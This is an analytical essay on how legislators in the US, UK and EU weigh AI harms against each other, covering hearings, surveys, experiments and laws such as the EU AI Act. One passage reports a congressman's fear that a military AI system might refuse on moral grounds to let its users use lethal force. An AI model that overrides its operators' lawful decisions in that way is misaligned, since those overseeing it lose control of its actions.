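The two parties are about equally represented, but Democrats mostly worry about the technology and Republicans mostly about losing it to a rival. The "dangers" row also includes concerns other than loss of control. Senator Mike Rounds talks about misuse, and Senator Chris Murphy is more concerned with lost jobs and AI's spiritual effects. Three of the members most concerned about safety have technical training: Bill Foster is a physicist, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's in machine learning.

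The models found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members. Those members may not care about the subject, or may have talked about it somewhere the search did not reach. The list also misses people who did speak, such as Representative Dusty Johnson, who told a House hearing in June 2025 that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. A reader who works in politics warned under the post that a member can say they are concerned about something and then vote against every bill on it.

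Campaigners also collect such statements. If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book that argues against building superintelligence, has a page of them titled *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* One lawmaker quoted there, objecting to the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, refuses to vote for "skynet and the rise of the machines". A fear of killer robots thus served as an argument for states' rights. The page shows that some members talk this way, but not how common such talk is.

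Fear of China and fear of losing control of AI can also appear in the same speech. At the June 2025 hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* of humans fighting an AI army that had escaped their control, then warned that China was trying to dominate AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025). Anyone counting the harms members mention would have to file that speech under loss of control, misuse by a foreign state, or both. The choice matters because fear of losing control is a reason to slow American companies down, while fear of China is usually a reason to speed them up.

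Outside hearings about superintelligence, members raise a much wider range of harms. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Min describes a 2026 gathering where one House member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots and another asked whether AI pornography of real people should be illegal. Representative Yassamin Ansari raised AI's energy use and its role in the war with Iran. Representative John McGuire feared that a military AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force. His concern is close to loss of control, since the system would be defying its users, though few people would group it with scenarios like *The Matrix*.

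### September 2026 in Washington

Members' priorities can appear to change within days. In the second week of September 2026, people at Anthropic warned publicly that AI could end humanity. On 11 September, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Later that day, *Scoop* (Solender, 2026) reported on a letter urging Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the House recess. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were meanwhile working on a safety bill. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, sources close to the talks said that the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had largely motivated the bill. None of the three senators is among the 21 names in the LessWrong post.

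The alarm did not produce a quick vote on the eleven AI bills already waiting for the House floor.

Before the warnings, on 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He had been warning about AI for some time, but mainly about its effect on work. Chueri and Törnberg cite an October 2025 report in which he warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. He seems to have started worrying about losing control of AI while still worrying about jobs. One senator is little evidence, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if concern about one harm crowded out concern about another.

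Many Republicans treated the same warnings as a sales pitch. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes members who were relaxed about the technology but deeply distrusted the companies building it. Raw Story leans left and may have picked the most dismissive quotes, and two Republicans, Cruz and Thune, were negotiating a bill. Still, the split resembles the one in the LessWrong post and helps explain why the Sanders bill "faces long odds" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

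### Peers compare the harms

Members rarely say explicitly that one AI harm matters more than another. Some of the clearest exceptions come from the House of Lords, the unelected upper house of the UK Parliament. On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates. Baroness Cass shared another peer's concern about what chatbots do to children, but was "even more worried about the risks of development of superintelligence", according to Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026).

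Peers held a second debate on 29 January, on whether the government should seek an international moratorium on superintelligence. The record, again in Hansard (2026), shows much more agreement about the danger than about what to do:

- Lord Hunt, who opened the debate, wanted an international agreement and pointed to the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.
- Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because President Trump would obstruct it.
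- Lord Strasburger called a moratorium with binding international rules "our only hope".
- Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, and suggested considering a legal duty on companies to open their models to the government's AI Security Institute.

Lord Stevenson came closest to arguing that concern about one harm crowds out another. He said the communications regulator, Ofcom, was struggling to enforce the Online Safety Act and "already has enough on its plate", and he doubted that it could take on superintelligence as well. On this view, online safety and superintelligence compete for the regulator's staff and time, even if they do not compete for members' sympathy. This is a practical objection to making one agency responsible for every AI harm, though a new agency or a larger budget would answer it.

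The Bishop of Hereford mentioned that AI might be catastrophic for employment, then set the subject aside as "another debate". This was a minor case of one harm displacing another, since each peer had about four minutes and the motion was about superintelligence. The title of a debate largely determines which harm ranks highest in it, because peers choose which debates to join, and those who put facial recognition first had little reason to come to this one. Debates of this type also end without a vote, so no peer had to give anything up for the harm they ranked highest.

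Ministers spoke as though they took the warnings seriously. On 3 February Lord Leong told peers that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to Hansard (2026). That same month the AI minister told the human rights committee it was welcome that discussion had moved away from "very long-term questions". Since 2030 was only four years away, either the two ministers were addressing different fears or the government had not settled on a view.

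On 4 June Lord Holmes asked about the case for a single AI bill covering every sector (Hansard (2026)). Another speaker said that peers had received briefings from technology companies promising productivity and from the creative industries and church leaders warning of dangers, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief. Members base their speeches partly on such material, so a harm may go unmentioned simply because no organized group raises it. When peers raised AI legislation again on 16 July, the government pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of the AI Security Institute (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

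### The British bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The campaign group ControlAI wrote the text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would also create powers to monitor and control such systems.

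Sobel is also a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published a report six days later. That report put present harms first and gave little space to its proposed ban on uncontrollable AI, while Sobel's bill covers only superintelligence. The simplest explanation for these different rankings is that a committee report has to satisfy a dozen members and fit a human rights mandate, while a Ten Minute Rule bill has to satisfy only its sponsor.

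On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. Stan reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. That is a wider range of parties than anything in the American evidence. Concern about superintelligence does not yet seem partisan in Britain, perhaps because neither main party has made opposition to AI regulation part of its identity.

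The letter asked Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. The bill will probably not become law, because bills without government backing seldom do, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes. Members often propose such bills to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Parliament scheduled its next stage, the second reading, for 13 November.

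Sobel's PoliticsHome article mentions a larger coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who recognize superintelligence as a security threat and support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Parliament has around 1,400 members, so the coalition is roughly 9% of them and the letter's signatories roughly 5%. The letter's signatories endorsed a ban, while the coalition's statement asks for regulation, which is easier to sign. Neither percentage is comparable with the 4% for Congress, because campaigners asked British members to sign, whereas the LessWrong author searched for statements American members had already made.

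All these counts partly measure campaigning. ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill and published the letter, and Lord Hunt thanked the group for its support when he opened the January debate. In the US, ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff and more than 195,000 messages from constituents. Members may still be sincere, since campaigns also persuade people. But a harm with a well-organized campaign will produce more speeches than an equally serious harm without one, and a rise in speeches about superintelligence may come as much from more briefings as from more worry.

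By the 30 November hearing, Burnham's language had moved toward the campaigners'. He told MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point", beyond which it could improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", which *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents as a core principle for all nations.

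Burnham had taken up something close to the letter's international request after his government had refused its domestic one. The letter may have influenced him, but so may the warning he had just received from the AI Security Institute and the jump in cyberattacks that month. The international request was also easier to grant, because a ban would have bound companies in Britain as soon as it took effect, while a shared principle will bind nobody until other governments agree to it and turn it into law.

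## Surveys of legislators and experiments on attention

Legislators choose when to speak, so debate records leave out those with little to say about AI. A survey can reach them too, and can give everyone the same answers to choose from. But most legislators ignore surveys, and those who reply to one about AI are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

### State legislators before ChatGPT

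*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of US state legislators. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, or about 2%. This was almost a year before ChatGPT came out, when AI policy mostly meant facial recognition, social media feeds and hiring software.

Of those who replied, 96% agreed that AI should be carefully managed, and 65% thought it better to start regulating now than to wait. When they had to choose, 73% called AI's social and ethical risks "a major concern" rather than something that would not be too difficult to address. Support was lower for particular laws. The top choices from a list of ten kinds of legislation were privacy (64%) and mandatory risk assessments for certain AI products (45%). Respondents could pick as many as they liked, so leaving out a kind of law does not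 necessarily mean opposing it.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in product and content recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

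The parties agreed that AI in general was risky. They disagreed about how formal the rules should be and about uses, such as policing, on which they already had opposing views.

With 129 replies, chance alone could move any overall figure by eight or nine points, and the party figures rest on about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators. Correcting for that leaves the 73% almost unchanged, because the parties gave similar answers, but nothing can correct for the 98% who did not reply. The survey also followed an email campaign about AI to the same legislators, which may have made the most interested legislators more likely to answer.

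The questionnaire had no item on AI escaping human control or causing mass casualties, and the closest item was on autonomous weapons. The survey is therefore good evidence that some legislators worried about present harms in 2021, but it doesn't show how they would have ranked catastrophic risk.

### Later surveys of officials and staff

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked local elected officials the same questions before and after the release of ChatGPT, surveying 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that other events between the two surveys may have contributed, but the size of the Republican shift suggests that the 2021 survey understates today's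 support for regulation.

These officials run counties, cities and townships, so their views are only a rough guide to those of state legislators. Most expected AI to bring more surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%) between 2025 and 2050, and 48% expected it to cost jobs in their own community. They were least sure about the largest dangers, with about a quarter answering "don't know" on international conflict and on war between great powers.

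On remedies, 80% favored stricter data privacy rules, 72% wanted rules to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair", and 52% favored audits of hiring software for bias. The 72% figure combines concerns that laws often treat separately, because an official who cared only about discrimination and one who cared only about dangerous malfunctions could both have said yes.

Two surveys from 2026 cover who should regulate AI but not which harm should come first. In March, 40 members of the Ohio legislature answered an anonymous poll, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). The reported percentages fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans. Eleven Democrats wanted federal regulation and one wanted state regulation. Among Republicans, ten wanted state regulation, seven wanted federal regulation and six were undecided. Only 10% of all respondents saw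 AI mainly as a threat to jobs.

Congressional aides look far less divided. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* describes a survey in which 57% supported a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, and support differed by only half a point between the parties. The wording probably explains some of this agreement, since few people object to a policy described as reasonable. The Ohio results also include no middle option.

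### Idaho's bail algorithms

Agreement on a general statement may not last once a bill names a specific harm. Jacobson and colleagues followed several state laws from this early period. In Idaho, the harm the bill addressed changed while legislators were working on it.

In *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, Chaney (2019), a Republican state representative, describes a bill he drafted on pretrial risk assessment tools. These tools score how likely an arrested person is to miss court or commit another crime if released, and judges can use the score in deciding on bail. Chaney recalls that in 2018 a movement that included his state's supreme court wanted to replace the right to bail with a system that relied on such tools. He opposed the movement and drafted the bill in response.

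The first version of the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118*, introduced on 8 February 2019, barred the state and its local governments from using such an algorithm until someone had shown it to be "free of bias". To meet that standard, the algorithm had to predict successfully at the same rate for people in legally protected groups as for others, and its errors had to be balanced between them.

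Those conditions are harder to meet than they look. Suppose half the defendants in one group would miss court, compared with a fifth in another. In each group, a tool correctly flags 80% of the people who would miss court and wrongly flags 20% of those who would not, so its error rates are the same for both. But among 100 people in the first group it flags 50, of whom 40 would miss court, and among 100 in the second it flags 32, of whom 16 would. A flag is therefore right 80% of the time for the first group and 50% for the second. Whether the tool meets the conditions depends on how a court interprets "predict successfully."

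At a House committee hearing on 19 February 2019, supporters said that the algorithms let racial bias into bail decisions. Representative Hartgen replied that the tools did not consider race or nationality. Mark Manweiler, who spoke for the state's criminal defense lawyers, said that the real injustice was the existing system of cash bail and that bias in algorithms was "a theoretical potential problem". Opponents treated algorithmic bias as a speculative harm that distracted from one people were already suffering. People now make the same complaint about the risk of extinction from AI.

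Chaney then changed the subject, stressing that nobody could see how much weight a tool gave to each factor. His ally Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, who was central to drafting the bill, called transparency "the heart and most important piece of this bill" whether or not anyone solved racial bias. Clayton's group represents companies that insure bail, which lose business when courts release people without it.

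The committee narrowly let the bill through, and the House amended it on 27 February. LegiScan's *ID H0118* (2019) records that the House passed it 66–2 on 4 March, the Senate amended it again and passed it 33–0, and the House accepted the changes 60–0. The governor signed it on 28 March. Jacobson and colleagues call the passage unanimous, which is true of the last two votes.

The final text of the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* opens the records behind a tool to public inspection, lets defendants see the calculations behind their own scores, and stops builders from using trade secrecy to withhold records in court. It does not contain the word "bias", so anyone counting state laws by their text would classify it as a transparency law and miss the concern about bias that it began with.

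Jacobson and colleagues conclude that mentioning racial bias triggered an existing partisan dispute, while mentioning secrecy did not. Chaney gives a different reason for dropping the requirement. He writes that the biggest resistance came when it emerged that nobody could show the tools to be free of bias, so the bill would have eliminated them, which he did not want.

Both accounts may be right, but we can't separate them in this case because the harm and the duty changed together. A law against bias had to set some requirement about bias, which amounted to a ban, while a law against secrecy only had to require disclosure. The harm a bill names can therefore decide whether it passes by determining how burdensome the remedy is, even if no member reacts to the name itself. Chaney did not think he had abandoned the issue of bias. He hoped researchers would use the open records to measure it,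 and a Boise State University professor told the committee that he wanted to try.

### Illinois and Colorado

The other cases allow some comparison, since each pair comes from one state within a few years.

| Law | Main harm in the debate | Duty | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, bail | Racial bias, then secrecy | Open records | Unanimous in the end |
| Illinois 2019, hiring | Secrecy and privacy | Notice and consent | Bipartisan |
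| Illinois 2021, hiring | Racial bias | Report applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado 2021, insurance | Racial discrimination | Self-testing and reports | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several, including racial bias | Pause on purchases, interim rules | Bipartisan |

Illinois required employers that used AI to review video interviews to tell applicants and get their consent. Two representatives of the Chamber of Commerce registered support for the requirement. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notice alone would do little about discrimination and would give employers cover to use the software. In 2021, legislators also asked certain employers for data on applicants' race, but provided no means of enforcement. A small group of Republicans voted no.

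Colorado's insurance law also had no enforcement mechanism, yet it split the legislature completely. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for drastic changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. A year later, some of the loudest opponents of the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill, a much stronger measure that restricted purchases by police and public schools.

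That last result is hard to explain by how the harm was named, because racial bias came up in both Colorado debates. The debates differed more in who opposed the bills. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only a security trade group and the company Clearview AI testified against it. Police, who would have used the technology, were divided, and the police chiefs' association favored a pause. The bill also bound government bodies instead of businesses, and state AI bills of that kind pass more often.

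Jacobson and colleagues call it "subsystem shopping" when sponsors choose the policy field in which other legislators will see a new issue. Linking facial recognition to schools as well as policing kept the debate from being only about crime. The researchers advise sponsors who want votes from both parties to present AI as creating a new problem, such as decisions that nobody can inspect, instead of worsening an old one.

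Loss of control is a very new problem, so by this reasoning it should attract support from both parties. But a frontier provision also resembles the Colorado insurance bill, because its costs fall on a few companies that can organize against it. Jacobson and colleagues expect agreement to shrink as AI developers lobby more effectively. They studied only laws that passed, so they cannot say which harms caused other bills to fail.

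### An experiment on legislators' attention

Two of the same researchers had already tested what gets a legislator to look at AI at all. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to send emails to more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. They assigned each office at random to one of six messages, which combined two features:

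- **Content:** a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank, which served as the control.
- **Frame:** technological competition, or AI's ethical implications.

One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match. Another was about growing competition between the US and China. The researchers then recorded which offices clicked on the links, registered for a webinar on AI, or attended it.

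Compared with the control, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, both in relative terms. The difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better. Schiff and Schiff (2024) explain in an article for the London School of Economics that the ethical frame engaged legislators in both parties as much as the competitive one.

Together with the Colorado insurance vote, the experiment suggests that a harm can attract members' attention without winning their votes. Republicans were as willing as Democrats to click on a message about ethics, but clicking takes little effort, and an assistant may have done it. No office received two of the emails, so each competed with the rest of the inbox rather than with a message about another harm. Whether time spent on one AI harm comes at the expense of another is a separate question, which researchers have mostly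 tested on the public.

### Whether extinction warnings distract the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the UK and the rest in the US. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

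Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing a kind of harm, how likely that harm is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how ratings changed among people who read the existential headlines, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
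| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many, some will look true by chance.

Warnings about extinction raised concern about extinction but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. Concern about present harms rose in Study 1 and fell by 0.42 points in Study 2. Critics of extinction talk would predict that fall, and it only just missed significance after the correction, but it did not recur in the larger Study 3. In all groups, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

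The experiments are good evidence against the claim that one alarming article makes readers care less about bias, but much weaker evidence about legislatures. A participant can give every harm a higher score, whereas a committee that spends a morning on one bill has less time for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes a similar distinction. It treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the questions of funding, expertise and regulators' attention unsettled.

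*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the claim that talk of extinction draws legislators' attention away from present harms, since attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside such talk. It might still have grown more without the talk of extinction.

Reading a few headlines is also a brief exposure. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, appeared at Harvard for about an hour of talk, moderated discussion and questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared 89 people's answers before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if development continues largely unimpeded, rose from around 50% to around 70%. Among the 15 people who knew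 little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

The audience at the Harvard event chose to come, and one of the researchers was the speaker. The researchers also did not ask about other harms, so the event cannot show whether attention to one harm distracts from others. It suggests that an hour of argument changes newcomers' views more than experts'. Many legislators are newcomers, and a hearing is more like the Harvard event than a page of headlines.

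### Messages that move people to act

Campaigners care less about ratings than about which message makes people sign a petition or write to a representative. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four random messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

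Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Inequality and mental health did poorly, though a single badly received message pulled mental health down. Existential risk came last overall, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

This method makes people choose among harms, so it models a crowded agenda better than the Zurich study's ratings do. In those ratings, concern about extinction did not displace concern about bias, but people who had to choose put jobs and children ahead of extinction. This suggests that if either kind of harm crowds out the other in the public's mind, present harms are more likely to crowd out extinction than the reverse.

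These results call for some caution because Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy organizations and tested specific wordings that other writers might have improved. People said what would move them, but nobody checked whether they then acted. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, since they tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. The highest-scoring message may therefore lead to fewer letters to legislators than one would expect from its score.

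The 2025 test also predates the September 2026 warnings from inside Anthropic. Trippenbach and colleagues had argued that three years of extinction warnings had failed to mobilize the public. The 2026 warnings reached politicians quickly, perhaps because they came from people who built the systems. Repeating the test would help measure whether they changed the wider public's willingness to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues do not want to drop catastrophic risk. They hope that anger about jobs and children will make AI a more important political issue, and that this will create demand for "structural measures" against severe risks too. This applies the argument for bundling to public opinion. Their test measured whether a message about children moves people, but not whether people moved by it would also support duties on frontier developers.

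### From worry to floor time

Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in surveys in five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. These results are compatible because respondents in the first kind of poll do not rank problems. Legislatures do rank subjects when they set their calendars, and under the theory of limited attention, a subject in the middle of the list can wait for years.

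Congressional staff report the same gap between concern about AI and expected legislation. In a survey from before May 2024, 63% said their member considered it important for Congress to prioritize legislation on AI risks, but only 13% expected Congress to pass AI regulation that year, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*. By contrast, 82% expected it to renew the Federal Aviation Administration's authority, which had a deadline but worried few voters.

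Staff were no more hopeful two years later. In April 2026, Punchbowl News found that 11% thought a federal AI framework likely to pass before the current Congress ends, compared with 43% for protections for children online and 48% for the farm bill. Half of Republican staff and 35% of Democratic staff expected the children's measure to pass. The two AI questions differ in wording and time span, so staff views may have changed despite the similar figures. Staff may also have doubted that a framework would pass because members disagreed about overriding state laws, not because members gave AI a low priority.

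The expectations favor child safety by about four to one. Staff gave no opinion on a bill combining the two subjects, but its chances might be closer to 11% than to 43%.

In the survey of local officials, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Schiff and Schiff found that legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more with the researchers' emails, so the legislators with the least time to learn about AI were also the hardest to reach with information about it. Some state legislatures meet for only about a month a year.

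## Single laws covering many harms: the EU, South Korea and Canada

Surveys and experiments can show which AI harms catch people's attention, but not what happens to a provision on frontier AI when the same bill covers other harms. The best evidence on that is the history of particular laws. In the early 2020s the European Union, South Korea and Canada each put very different AI harms into one bill. The EU and South Korean bills became law, and the Canadian bill died in committee.

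A case history can establish the order of events. If a clause was already in a draft before ChatGPT came out, alarm about ChatGPT cannot explain why it was added. A history can sometimes show what negotiators exchanged, if they published successive drafts or described the deal afterward. But it cannot show what would have happened to the same clause in a separate bill, because nobody introduced one. With only three cases, a chance event such as a prime minister's resignation can also determine one of the three outcomes. Partial comparisons help a little, such as Canada's earlier attempt to pass a similar privacy bill without an AI act attached.

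### The EU adds models to a law about uses

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as governments scoring citizens on their general behavior, put strict duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and required that people be told when they were talking to a chatbot. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which developers release without one particular use in mind. A developer whose model could explain how to make a nerve agent would have had no duties under the draft until somebody built the model into a product for one of the listed uses.

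The Council, where national governments sit, and the directly elected European Parliament then had to agree on changes. The Council's position dates from 6 December 2022 and Parliament's from 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online.

The Council's text would have applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI, with the details left to a later decision by the Commission. ChatGPT cannot have been the reason for this clause, because it came out on 30 November 2022, only six days before the Council adopted the text. Parliament developed its position over the following months, when ChatGPT was constantly in the news, and went further by putting duties directly on developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products. These developers would have had to test their models, reduce risks to health, safety, rights and democracy, and publish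 a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

The two bodies also disagreed about live facial recognition in public places. Parliament wanted a complete ban, while governments wanted to let police use it for serious crimes.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on foundation models and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead. The rules on these models and on police use of AI were both still unsettled when the final negotiation began on 6 December. Negotiators first agreed on the outline of the model rules, then spent most of the last day on police use. They reached a deal on the night of 8 December.

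| Subject | Parliament wanted | Governments wanted | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police | Complete ban | Use against serious crime | Ban, with exceptions for finding victims, stopping imminent threats and locating suspects in serious crimes |
| Emotion recognition at work and school | Ban | No ban | Ban, except for medical or safety reasons |
| General-purpose models | Risk duties for all foundation models | Details later, and codes of conduct for the three objectors | Paperwork duties for all, risk duties for the most capable |

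This looks like a trade in which Parliament gave up its complete ban on live facial recognition to get binding rules on models, and governments accepted those rules to keep their exceptions for the police. But the table is equally consistent with negotiators splitting the difference on each subject separately. The compromise on facial recognition was close to the Commission's 2021 draft, which also combined a ban with exceptions, and that is roughly where the two sides would meet without any trade. These negotiations happen in private, with no public transcript, so the published texts don't show which explanation is right.

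The two subjects were in any case linked in a weaker sense, because nothing bound anyone until negotiators had agreed on everything. Failure to agree on facial recognition would also have blocked the model rules, and vice versa. Parliament formally approved the deal in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### Bans, high-risk uses and the largest models

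The final act treats three groups of harms very differently. The table draws on the act's 2024 text, in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), and on the EU's July 2026 changes.

| | Prohibited practices (Article 5) | High-risk systems (Article 6 and Annex III) | Models with systemic risk (Articles 51 and 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | The practice itself, such as social scoring | Use in one of eight areas, including hiring, credit and policing | Training computation above 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision |
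| Duty | Do not sell it or use it | Manage risks, check data, keep records, allow human oversight | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| Largest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties apply from | February 2025 | December 2027 | August 2025 |

The maximum fine for a large company is the higher of the two amounts. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion for a prohibited practice and up to €600 million for neglecting the dangers of a frontier model.

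The EU's higher fines for social scoring than for catastrophic risk more likely reflect the type of duty than a ranking of the harms. A ban specifies exactly what a company must not do, so breaking it is hard to excuse, while a duty to "assess and mitigate" risks leaves room for honest mistakes. Besides imposing fines, the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a developer with many European customers, this could cost more than 3% of turnover.

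The threshold is crude and provisional. It is based on the number of basic arithmetic operations used to train a model, on the assumption that more computation gives a more capable model. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold without a new law. It was already reviewing the figure in 2026, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

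The category of systemic risk is also broader than its name suggests. The definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, provided that they come from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread widely. Easier access to biological weapons, loss of control and discrimination on a large enough scale all qualify. The frontier provision therefore combines several kinds of harm, as the Act as a whole does. This may have made it easier for members who cared mostly about rights to support the provision, but it also means that a developer's safety team, and the officials who check its work, have to cover bias as well as biological weapons.

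### The Digital Omnibus

Survival to enforcement is the hardest of the four marks of rank to achieve, and the EU offers an unusually clear test of it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legislators could have reopened any part of the act, so what they changed and what they left alone give some indication of how secure each part was.

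The negotiations were rushed because most of the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council had hoped for a deal in late April, but a dispute about products already covered by EU safety law delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a provisional agreement in May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

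| Obligation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Staff training in AI | Ensure a sufficient level | Support it, with no set level |
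| Systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on developers of models with systemic risk | In force, with fines from 2 August 2026 | No change |

The delay for high-risk uses is longer than the sixteen months shown in the table, because the duties apply to a system sold before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. A company that puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to new customers after the deadline without meeting the requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

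Reopening a law can also add protection. The Commission had not proposed a ban on "nudification" systems, but Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations. It prohibits selling systems that are designed to make nudified images or whose makers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Prohibited practices carry the higher fine, so a company that sells a nudification app now faces a maximum more than twice as high as a developer that releases a frontier model without checking whether it helps people make weapons.

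The frontier provision did not change. By late 2026 the rules on models were enforceable, although the Commission's first draft had left them out. The rules on hiring and credit, which had been central to that draft, were not enforceable. This is the opposite of what one would expect if concern about present harms pushed out the frontier provision.

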